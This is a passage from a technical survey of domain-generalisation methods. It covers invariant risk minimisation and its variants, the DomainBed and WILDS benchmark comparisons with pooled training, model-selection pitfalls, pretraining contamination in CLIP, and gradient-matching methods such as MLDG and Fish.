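Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a positive result without assuming linear relations or normal distributions. They divide the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and consider every possible domain with the same distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$. Everything else may change. Any exact solution of the nested problem then has the smallest possible worst-case risk over all these domains, provided that

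- every continuous representation that is invariant across the sources is invariant across all domains,
- the sources together cover all possible values of $X_1$,
- the feature space has more dimensions than $X_1$, and
- the density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous (for regression), or no value of $X_1$ determines the class with certainty (for classification).

The theorem depends mainly on its first condition, which excludes representations like the sum of greenness and brightness. Nobody has yet determined which sets of source domains satisfy this condition in this general setting. The example with two stable inputs does not contradict the theorem, since the set of all possible domains includes some where the second input is unstable. The last condition is hard to satisfy with ordinary photographs, which usually leave little doubt about the class. It is sufficient but not necessary, so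 IRM may work without it. The proof also assumes an exact solution and does not cover IRMv1.

Arjovsky and colleagues expected pooled training to do well when people assign labels by looking at the images, because the relation between image and label is then often stable. They expected IRM to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, for example when a model must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

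### A game with one classifier per domain

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the inner problems and allows non-linear classifiers. Each of the $M$ source domains gets its own classifier $v_e$, and the model predicts with their average. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the averaged model's loss in its own domain. The classifiers are at equilibrium when changing any one of them alone cannot reduce the loss in its domain.

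At an equilibrium, the average of the classifiers is an invariant predictor. If some classifier $v'$ were better than the average in domain $e$, replacing $v_e$ with $Mv'-\sum_{q\ne e}v_q$ would make the average equal to $v'$ and lower the loss in that domain, so the classifiers would not be at an equilibrium. The converse also holds. Both directions require that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, which is true for linear classifiers but not for classifiers with bounded weights.

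The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. If the best coefficient for a feature is 1 in one domain and 3 in the other, the average jumps between 1 and 3 as training alternates between the two classifiers, and the separate coefficients grow without limit. Ahuja and colleagues observed similar oscillations on coloured pictures of clothing. Training accuracy alternated between about 88%, when the model relied on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. They stopped training in the low state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This worked because they knew the misleading cue raised training accuracy.

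They tested one version that learns a representation and one that passes the raw image to the classifiers. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Data | Pooled training | IRMv1 | Game, raw image | Game, learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10.5 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Coloured clothing | 22.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
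| Coloured shapes | 10.0 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
| Clothing with patches of noise | 20.1 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

The game was more accurate than IRMv1 on only one of the four datasets, but its results varied much less between runs. Learning a representation in the outer problem did not help consistently. On the coloured shapes, no method did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

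### Averaged classifiers and a broader test

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that training and testing practices had distorted comparisons of IRM methods. Earlier studies using Coloured MNIST computed each gradient on all 50,000 training images. With batches of about 1,000, the average accuracy of seven IRM variants rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the differences between them almost disappeared.

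Earlier studies tested on a single target, where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of images. Zhang and colleagues used 19 targets, with disagreement rates from 5% to 95%. The game beat IRMv1 at 90% but did worse below 40%. With the original large batches, its best and worst accuracies were 8.8 points apart, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1. Small batches reduced these gaps to 1.7 and 2.0 points, respectively. Pooled training averaged 49.2% accuracy with a gap of 90.7 points, almost the same as a model that uses only colour would score.

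Their own method, BLOC-IRM, restores the nesting that IRMv1 removed. The inner problem fits a classifier $v_e$ in each domain separately, and the model uses the average $\bar v$. The outer problem is

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\bar v\circ\Phi)+\gamma\,\|\nabla_vR_e(\bar v\circ\Phi)\|^2\Big],\qquad \bar v=\frac1M\sum_e v_e(\Phi).$$

The penalty is necessary because an average of good classifiers may not be good in any domain. If the best coefficients in two domains are 1 and 3, their average of 2 is wrong in both. The penalty favours representations for which the best coefficients agree. In practice, the inner problem is one gradient step per domain, and the nested gradient passes through that step.

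The comparison below includes IRMv0, which trains the representation and a single classifier jointly with the same type of penalty, and BIRM, a Bayesian variant of IRM. The first dataset has coloured objects, the second combines photographs with misleading digits, and the third, CelebA, has faces to classify as smiling or not, with hair colour as the misleading cue. Each entry gives the average accuracy in per cent over several targets, followed by the gap between the best and worst accuracies.

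| Method | Coloured objects | Photographs with digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 41.1 (86.4) | 40.4 (85.5) | 72.4 (10.7) |
| IRMv1 | 64.4 (4.2) | 61.5 (7.2) | 72.5 (10.2) |
| IRMv0 | 62.4 (5.4) | 60.1 (8.8) | 72.4 (10.4) |
| BIRM | 65.1 (3.3) | 63.0 (5.2) | 72.9 (9.9) |
| BLOC-IRM | 66.0 (4.1) | 63.7 (4.9) | 73.4 (8.8) |

The difference between IRMv0 and BLOC-IRM is the closest available measure of what nesting adds to IRM, though it is imperfect because BLOC-IRM also fits a separate classifier in each domain. The difference is about 3.6 points on the first two datasets and 0.9 on the face dataset, with standard deviations of around 0.3. BLOC-IRM is only one point better than pooled training on the face dataset, where the misleading correlation is more realistic, and its advantage on PACS and VLCS is about 0.4 points.

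### IRM in 2026

IRMv1 remains the usual form of IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification, using training domains built so that the strength of the misleading correlation differs between them. IRM depends on this variation, which ready-made collections of domains may lack.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, September 2026) addresses a different problem from IRM, so it does not change the results on IRM. Its bi-level method builds on group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity portraits. It does not look for a classifier that is optimal in every group. The inner problem trains the last layer on the training groups. The outer problem trains the feature network and sets the degree of robustness,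 using validation data with group labels. The paper's main results do not include IRM.

In the portrait experiment, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. Accuracy on the worst group was 59.2% with the standard group method, 72.4% with an earlier extension that also perturbs the features, and 82.8% with the bi-level method. Choosing the robustness settings by grid search instead of learning them gave 82.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than learning the settings, possibly from training the feature network on labelled validation data that the standard method uses only to choose settings.

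## The comparison with pooled training since 2020

By the middle of 2020, several methods had beaten pooled training in their own papers, but the baseline's accuracy varied between papers by more than the methods improved on it. DomainBed compared the methods using the same network and the same amount of tuning for each. Pooled training was about as accurate as the best nested method, and later studies have mostly made the baseline stronger. It still cannot account for domains that label the same input differently, and it may reduce accuracy on some domains to raise the average.

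### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their study in July 2020 with nine algorithms and published a larger version in 2021 with fourteen. The scores below come from the 2021 version, whose algorithms include pooled training, MLDG, IRM, CORAL and adaptive risk minimisation (ARM). ARM is a meta-learning method that trains a model to adjust its predictions to a batch of unlabelled images from one domain. CORAL has no nested problem and penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features.

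Every algorithm fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, except on the two datasets made from MNIST digits. All algorithms used the same data augmentation: random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. The 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and target domain also varied common hyperparameters such as the learning rate, so no algorithm had to use values chosen for another.

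Researchers usually repeat an experiment with new random seeds but keep the hyperparameters fixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the hyperparameter search, so their error margins also reflect luck in the search. They trained 58,000 networks in total.

### Choosing a model without target data

The search produces 20 models for each algorithm and target, and the researcher has to choose one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

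- Source validation keeps back a fifth of the images in each source domain and chooses the model that is most accurate on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each without one of the source domains, and chooses the settings with the best average accuracy on the missing domains. A final model with these settings then trains on all the sources.
- Target validation chooses the model that is most accurate on a fifth of the target images.

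Target validation uses labels that the definition of domain generalisation rules out. It also favours methods whose results vary a lot. Suppose the target accuracies of one method's 20 models are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The best model will reach about 71.9% on average. If another method has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3 points, its best model will reach about 75.6% on average. The second method looks 3.7 points better, although a user without target labels could expect 70% from either.

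On Colored MNIST, IRM beat pooled training by 67.7% to 57.8% with target validation, but only by 52.0% to 51.5% with source validation. A model that ignores colour is less accurate on the source domains, so source validation tends to rule out the settings that make IRM work.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results with target validation only as a reference, and they allow each algorithm one evaluation on the target per setting, at the end of training. Without such a limit, researchers could train on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also consider an algorithm incomplete if its inventors do not specify how to choose its settings.

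Leave-one-domain-out validation is itself a bi-level procedure. The outer problem is to find the hyperparameters that give the best performance on a held-out source domain, and the inner problem is to train a model on the remaining sources. This method usually led to worse models than source validation did. One likely reason is that the trial models train on fewer domains than the final model, so the best hyperparameters for the trial models may not be the best for the final one.

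### Scores on five datasets

The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen domains under source validation, with standard errors over the three repetitions. The averages leave out both digit datasets.

| Dataset | Pooled training | MLDG | ARM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 1.0 | 85.1 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
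| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 64.8 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.7 ± 0.9 | 45.5 ± 0.3 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.1 | 35.5 ± 0.2 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

MLDG's lead of 0.3 points over pooled training comes entirely from TerraIncognita, where the difference of 1.6 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2. On the other four datasets together, MLDG is slightly behind. Most of the gap between pooled training and both ARM and IRM comes from DomainNet. CORAL, the most accurate of the five, doesn't use a virtual step. It was at least as accurate as MLDG on four datasets and within 0.1 points of it on TerraIncognita.

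The choice of rule matters more than the choice between MLDG and pooled training:

| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 63.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| MLDG | 63.6 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| ARM | 61.7 | 60.1 | 63.1 |
| IRM | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 64.6 | 63.4 | 65.6 |

On TerraIncognita alone, pooled training scored 41.4%, 46.1% or 53.0%, depending on the model-selection rule. MLDG beat it by 4.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation but trailed it by 1 point with target validation. MLDG's hyperparameter search therefore did not produce better models than pooled training's, although leave-one-domain-out validation happened to select better ones.

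Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats pooled training by more than one point on average under any model-selection rule. In their own results, however, CORAL leads by an average of 1.8 points across all seven datasets with leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the improvements they found over pooled training was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The methods score similarly partly because of their design. MLDG with a virtual step of length zero is pooled training, and the search can set the penalties in other methods close to zero. Nesting may therefore still have an effect, even though it gave no reliable gain with 20 trials and a realistic selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that a negative result like theirs applies only to the setting they tested.

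Much of the strength of the pooled-training baseline comes from the network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised its average on the five datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%, while augmentation added only 0.8 points with the larger network. Methods also scored lower in DomainBed's common setting than in their published results. RSC had reported 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in DomainBed, just below pooled training. The most accurate nested method on these five datasets, by Jia and Zhang, has a published average of 66.5%.

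Average scores do not show why a method fails. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, distinguishes four causes: the model may fit even the source data poorly, its features may not separate the target classes, the target features may be misaligned with the source features, or the classifier learned on the source data may not work on the target data. Nested methods mostly address the last two. They cannot help much if the features extracted from a sketch contain too little information about the object it depicts.

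### Natural shifts in WILDS

The WILDS benchmark of 2021 collects distribution shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue images from new hospitals, animal photographs from new camera sites and product reviews by new customers. It addresses the complaint that some benchmarks test shifts few people face, such as classifying cartoons with a model trained without them.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, reproduce its official results for Amazon reviews. A language model predicts a rating of one to five stars from the text of a review, and each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 1,252 reviewers and the test set 1,334 others. The second column gives the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, so accuracy is lower for a tenth of the reviewers.

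| Method | Average accuracy | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.0 ± 0.1 | 54.2 ± 0.8 |
| CORAL | 71.1 ± 0.3 | 52.9 ± 0.8 |
| IRM | 70.3 ± 0.6 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
| Group robust optimisation | 70.0 ± 0.5 | 53.3 ± 0.8 |

Pooled training is best in both columns. IRM had far more source domains here than on any of the image benchmarks, so a shortage of domains probably does not explain its lower scores. A better explanation is that some reviewers are more generous than others. If two people give different ratings to the same words, no representation of the text can make the relation between text and rating the same for both. Zhu and colleagues give no WILDS results for MLDG or ARM, so this comparison tests the nested approach only through IRM's single-level penalty.

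### Stronger baselines and other kinds of data

Pooled training has improved since 2020. Teterwak and colleagues tuned it further and called the result ERM++. According to their paper, as quoted by Zhu and colleagues, ERM++ beat both the earlier pooled baselines and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. A newer nested method therefore needs to beat ERM++, not just the 2020 figure of 63.3%. But MLDG might also gain from the same tuning, so a fair comparison would apply it to both.

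Dong, Li and colleagues extended the question beyond single images in a May 2026 benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and vibration signals, and compared pooled training with eight specialised methods, none of which they describe as meta-learning. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, and used source validation to choose between them.

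They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements and that none is best in every case. The table shows average percentage accuracy for pooled training, two of the specialised methods and a model trained on the target domain. Both action datasets use video and sound.

| Task | Pooled training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
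| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| Faults in a motor | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

MBCD illustrates the second conclusion. It has the highest accuracy in the kitchens and the lowest of all nine methods on motor faults. The first conclusion is too pessimistic. MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of signal from another, beat pooled training in average accuracy by 1.0 to 8.3 points, on all four tasks and with every other combination of signals on the two action datasets. Pooled training is therefore easier to beat on data with several kinds of signal than on DomainBed, at least with extra training tasks that exploit the link between the signals. It is not yet known whether nested training would help there.

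### Test domains in the pretraining data

All these comparisons assume that the target domain is new to the model, which is doubtful for networks trained on images collected across the web. CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with their captions, recognises sketches and paintings much better than older networks. This may be because it generalises better, or because its training data included many sketches and paintings.

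*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the second explanation. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but this left in other images in the same style as the test images. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or similar renditions. The researchers therefore labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a web collection of 200 million images. They set the classifier's threshold high enough that about 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set were classified correctly.

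They then trained CLIP from scratch on training sets of equal size. The accuracies are averages over standard test sets, including those of DomainNet.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the renditions from the training set hardly changed accuracy on photographs but almost halved accuracy on renditions. On test sets cleaned with the same classifier, the model trained on photographs classified 17.8% of renditions correctly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

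DomainBed's networks start from ImageNet weights. ImageNet is much cleaner but still contains renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up at least 0.4% of its 1.28 million training images, or about 5,000 pictures, which is half as many as PACS contains in all four domains. Pooled training and MLDG start from the same weights, so these images do not directly favour pooled training, but they mean that sketches are not a completely new domain for either method.

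Web-trained models leave little room to compare methods on PACS. Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model, using pooled data from three domains, and reached 98.6% on the fourth. On the multimodal benchmark, a large CLIP model without any training on the source domains reached 91.1% on the actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures, 20 points more than the best specialised method. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the broad visual knowledge in web data, which probably includes many cartoons, given the CLIP experiment. On the kitchen videos, the best general model they tried, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, reached only 39.7%, against 59.8% for pooled training. Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

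### When one classifier is enough

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of when pooling should be hard to beat. They compare the lowest possible error of a classifier that sees only the input $x$ with that of one that also receives some information $m$ about the domain, such as the name of the hospital. Both errors are averages over domains drawn at random. Let $f_{\text{pool}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{info}}(x,m)$ be the two best classifiers, $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{info}}$ their errors, and $\gamma(x,m)$ the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels given $x$ and $m$. Then

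$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}(X)\ne f_{\text{info}}(X,M)\}\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{info}}\;\le\;\Pr\big(f_{\text{pool}}(X)\ne f_{\text{info}}(X,M)\big).$$

Information about the domain helps when it often changes the best label and when the new label is much more likely than the alternatives. If a single classifier is best in every domain, both bounds are zero.

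In the fever example from the first section, the village practice records a fever above 38 °C and the ward above 37.5 °C. Suppose each place has half of the patients, and a fifth of the readings in each lie between the two thresholds, with the same distribution in both. A classifier given only the reading is wrong for half of the patients in this range, so its error is 10%. A classifier also given the place makes no errors. The reading and the place together determine the label, so $\gamma=1$, and both bounds give the correct difference of 10 percentage points.

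Zhu and colleagues use the term "posterior drift" for a conditional shift strong enough to change the best label. They measure it by the probability $\varepsilon$ that two pieces of domain information, drawn at random for the same input, lead to different best labels. When two such labels differ, at least one must differ from the pooled label, so the pooled label is wrong for the domain at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the time. If $\gamma$ never falls below some value $\gamma_0$, the loss from pooling is at least $\gamma_0\varepsilon/2$. In the fever example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so this bound guarantees 5 of the 10 points.

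The result also applies to most nested methods. MLDG and IRM predict from the input alone, so their average error over random domains cannot be lower than $R_{\text{pool}}$ either. ARM can do better because it receives a batch of images from the target domain. It had the highest score on Colored MNIST with source validation, 56.2% against 51.5% for pooled training. A plausible reason is that ARM can estimate from unlabelled digits how often colour and shape go together, which differs between the domains.

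The theory does not fully explain the DomainBed results. It concerns the best possible classifier for the whole population of domains, while a model on PACS learns from only three. A single classifier may well be right for photographs, cartoons and sketches alike, but training on photographs and cartoons does not determine how to classify sketches. Nested training could still help to find that classifier, because the theory rules out only a gain over the best pooled classifier, and pooled training on three domains may be far from reaching it.

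Zhu and colleagues tested the theory by adding a description of the domain to the input of an ordinary pooled model. On PACS, where they expect a single classifier to be enough, this raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small image model and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. On Amazon reviews, they added 20 other texts by the same reviewer, without the ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, about the baseline's margin of error, and accuracy at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%.

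In one experiment, models predicted how different people had rated sentences, from very negative to very positive. Pooled training predicted 49.1% of the individual ratings correctly and IRM 48.1%. Adding facts about the person, such as age and the region where they grew up, raised accuracy to 90.5%. A gain this large is surprising, since people of the same age and region often disagree. Possible explanations to check are that the same people appear in the training and test data, or that the descriptions identify individuals.

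### Averages and the hardest domains

Pooled training may also compare well because researchers average results across domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note that an average error of 25% could mean perfect predictions in three-quarters of the domains and only wrong ones in the rest. A method that improved results in the worst domains but made them slightly worse in the others would look useless in a table of averages. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to quantile risk minimisation, an objective intended to improve results in harder domains. It minimises the loss that a model stays below in a chosen share of domains, such as 90%.

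Dwork and colleagues ask how many source domains a learner needs to keep its error below a threshold $\tau$ in almost every domain. They assume only that some available classifier has an error below $\tau$ by a margin $\alpha$ in every domain. Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ throughout the first group and above $\tau$ throughout the second. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. If $d$ is large, a classifier's success in some domains is weak evidence that it will succeed in others, because for any group of domains in the shattered set, some classifier succeeds in that group and fails in the rest.

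Their algorithm chooses the classifier with the smallest error in its worst source domain. With $n$ source domains and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains where its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can in general do better by more than the logarithmic factor. The dimension is never much larger than the VC dimension, the usual measure of a classifier family's complexity, and it can be far smaller if the domains are alike.

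Pooled training does not guarantee good performance in every domain. In an example by Dwork and colleagues, one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain. Another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the other half, which is no better than guessing if there are two equally common classes. Pooled training selects the second classifier because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

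More source domains make this worse. With three sources of equal size, pooled training picks the safe classifier if at least two of them belong to the bad half, which happens half the time. With a hundred sources, it does so only about 2% of the time, because the observed average comes close to the true one. The worst-case rule picks the safe classifier unless every source belongs to the good half, which has a probability of one in eight with three sources and practically zero with a hundred.

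The experiments have not yet confirmed this advantage. Group robust optimisation, which also concentrates on the worst source domain, averaged 60.7% on the five DomainBed datasets, 2.6 points below pooled training. On Amazon reviews, it was slightly behind pooled training even at the tenth percentile, where it should have been ahead. One possible reason is that a large network can fit all its source domains almost perfectly. When it does, the worst source error is as close to zero as the average and no longer helps to choose between models.

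The guarantee is also of little use when there are few source domains. With three domains and a failure probability of 5%, the term $\log(1/\delta)/n$ alone is about 1, so the bound on the share of bad domains is uninformative, since a share can never exceed 100%. Small benchmarks cannot measure the tail either. PACS has four domains, so its worst quarter is a single domain, and a gain there could reflect a peculiarity of sketches or cartoons. WILDS, with more than a thousand test reviewers, is much better suited to measuring the tail.

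## Matching gradients in place of nesting, 2021 to 2026

The nested methods in DomainBed were hardly more accurate than pooled training, and computing second derivatives can make training several times slower. A first-order approximation of MLDG shows that its virtual step favours weights at which the domains have similar gradients. Ordinary gradient steps on one domain after another have nearly the same effect, which suggests that MLDG can do without second derivatives. Methods built on this idea are about as accurate as MLDG but only slightly more accurate than pooled training, and part of that gain comes from changes to the optimiser.

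### MLDG to first order

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at $w$. For a small step size $\alpha$,

$$L_B(w-\alpha g_A)\approx L_B(w)-\alpha\,g_A\cdot g_B .$$

As Li and colleagues noted when they introduced MLDG, its objective is therefore approximately

$$L_A(w)+\beta L_B(w)-\alpha\beta\,g_A\cdot g_B .$$

The first two terms are the pooled training loss. The third favours a large inner product, which means that a step on $A$ also lowers the loss on $B$.

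The one-parameter example from the first section involves only a conflict. Call its parameter $v$ and add a second parameter, $u$, for which the value 1 is best in both domains:

$$L_A=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac12(v-2)^2,\qquad L_B=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac32v^2 .$$

At $u=0$ and $v=1$, the gradients are $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$. They agree on $u$, which adds 1 to their inner product, and conflict on $v$, which adds $-3$, so the inner product is $-2$. A step of size 0.1 on $A$ should therefore raise the loss on $B$ by about 0.2. The exact increase is 0.22.

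Pooled training ends at $u=1$ and $v=0.5$. Adding the inner-product term with $\beta=1$ leaves $u$ at 1 and lowers $v$ to 0.41, where MLDG with random splits also ends. This raises the inner product from $-2.25$ to $-1.96$, so the gradients conflict slightly less.

The term does not speed up learning of the shared parameter. The part of the inner product that comes from $u$ is $(u-1)^2$, which is largest far from the shared minimum, so the term weakens the pull towards that minimum by a tenth. Long gradients raise the inner product as well as similar ones:

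$$g_A\cdot g_B=\tfrac14\|g_A+g_B\|^2-\tfrac14\|g_A-g_B\|^2 .$$

Near the end of pooled training, the two domains' gradients almost cancel, so MLDG's gradient term acts as a penalty on the difference between them. This resembles the gradient penalty in IRMv1. If the network fits every source domain perfectly, all the gradients are zero, so the penalty gives no basis for choosing between such solutions.

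The term may also be small in practice. Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.0005 on PACS. With that step size, the term changes the gradient by a tenth only in directions where the second derivative is about 200.

### Fish

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, proposed rewarding the inner product between the gradients of every pair of source domains. Differentiating this inner product requires second derivatives, so they approximated the derivative with an algorithm called Fish, which is nearly identical to the fast sequential version of MLDG that Li and colleagues published in 2020. A copy of the weights takes one ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ on each source domain, in random order, and ends at $\tilde w$. The original weights $w$ then move part of the way to $\tilde w$.

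The second step on the copy starts from a point that the first step has already moved, and this produces the matching. With $H_B$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $L_B$, a step on $A$ followed by one on $B$ gives

$$w-\tilde w\approx\alpha(g_A+g_B)-\alpha^2H_B\,g_A .$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\alpha^2H_A\,g_B$. The gradient of $g_A\cdot g_B$ is $H_Ag_B+H_Bg_A$, so the average over both orders is

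$$\mathbb{E}[w-\tilde w]\approx\alpha\,\nabla\Big[L_A+L_B-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,g_A\cdot g_B\Big].$$

Fish therefore follows the approximate MLDG objective with half the reward for matching. First-order MLDG also keeps exactly half of that reward if random splitting holds out each domain equally often. To this order of approximation, dropping the nested derivative has the same effect as halving the virtual step. In the example, Fish and first-order MLDG both end at $v=0.46$ with a step size of 0.1 and at 0.41 with 0.2. The earlier value of 0.38 for first-order gradients applies when $B$ is always held out.

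Fish also resembles Reptile, an older meta-learning algorithm, but Reptile takes all the steps of one round on the same task, so it matches gradients within a task.

### What Fish achieved

Shi and colleagues first tested a linear model on artificial data with one stable cue and one cue specific to each domain. Half of the examples had neither cue and the label 0. Another 40% had both cues and the label 1. The remaining 10% had only the stable cue, and 70% of these had the label 0. A model trained on the pooled data learned to predict 1 only when the domain's own cue was present, which gave 97% accuracy on the sources. Accuracy fell to 57% on the target, whose own cue the model had never seen. A model trained with Fish relied on the stable cue and reached 93% on both the sources and the target.

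The second test used pictures of squares and ovals. Each source domain had its own two colours, one per shape, but colour did not indicate shape in the target domain. With 10 source domains, Fish classified more than 90% of the target images correctly, while pooled training was close to guessing and needed at least 40 domains to reach 95%. Reptile's accuracy stayed at 50%. Optimising the inner product directly, with second derivatives, was about as accurate as Fish but took ten times as long.

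Results on WILDS were less even. The table gives the main results, with the benchmark's official scores for pooled training.

| Task | Measure | Pooled training | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Tumours in tissue images | Accuracy | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Toxic online comments | Accuracy in the worst group | 56.0% | 72.8% |
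| Wild animals | Macro F1 (average score per species) | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| Amazon reviews | Accuracy at the tenth percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Much of the largest gain, on toxic comments, probably came from sampling. Fish treated each combination of a demographic group and a label as a domain and took equal-sized batches from the domains it sampled, so rare combinations counted for more than in pooled training. Reweighting the groups without matching gradients reached 66.2%. On every task except wealth, Fish fine-tuned a model that had first been trained on pooled data, and the tissue result depends on that starting point. Accuracy was 79.1% when the initial model had been trained on a tenth of the data and 63.5% when it had converged, a far larger difference than the one between the methods. Shi and colleagues suggest that Fish failed on animals and reviews because those datasets have hundreds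 or thousands of domains.

On DomainBed, Fish averaged 67.1% over seven datasets, against 67.0% for pooled training and 66.8% for MLDG. Compared with pooled training, it gained 1.5 points on DomainNet and lost 2.1 on TerraIncognita. It also scored slightly lower, at 51.6%, on Colored MNIST, which is designed around a misleading cue.

A control experiment ran the same procedure on randomly grouped batches to test whether the domains matter. Random grouping lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 66.5% on OfficeHome and from 85.5% to 83.9% on PACS, but made no difference on VLCS. Separating the domains therefore helps the procedure on some datasets, although Fish only equalled pooled training on PACS.

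It is also unclear how well Fish aligns gradients. Shi and colleagues found that gradients from different domains were more similar after training with Fish than after pooled training. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, found instead that gradient angles fluctuated strongly from one update to the next on Colored MNIST and PACS. They attribute this to Fish's sequential steps, so they train a separate copy of the model on each domain from the same starting point and then combine the changes.

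### Arithmetic meta-learning

*Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) argued that sequential steps also give some domains too much weight. Suppose each step moves the weights halfway to the best weights for one domain. After one step for each of three domains, the end point consists of one eighth of the starting weights, one eighth of the first domain's optimum, a quarter of the second's and half of the third's. Moving from the starting weights towards this end point therefore weights the domains in the proportions 1:2:4, favouring the most recent.

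Their arithmetic method averages the models reached after each of the three steps and moves towards that average. The first step contributes to all three models, the second to two and the third to one, so the steps are weighted 3:2:1. The three optima then have the proportions 7:6:4, which is much more even. Wang and colleagues show that any fixed weights for the steps still produce gradient matching.

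But the arithmetic method weights the three optima more evenly than Fish only when $\eta$ exceeds about 0.32. With very small steps, Fish weights them equally and the arithmetic method weights them 3:2:1. In the main experiments, each domain gets a single plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.00005, which is unlikely to cover a third of the distance to its optimum. Random ordering also evens out the weights over many rounds under either method. The argument applies better when each domain gets several steps. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of steps on PACS, the arithmetic method kept improving, while Fish improved at first and then declined.

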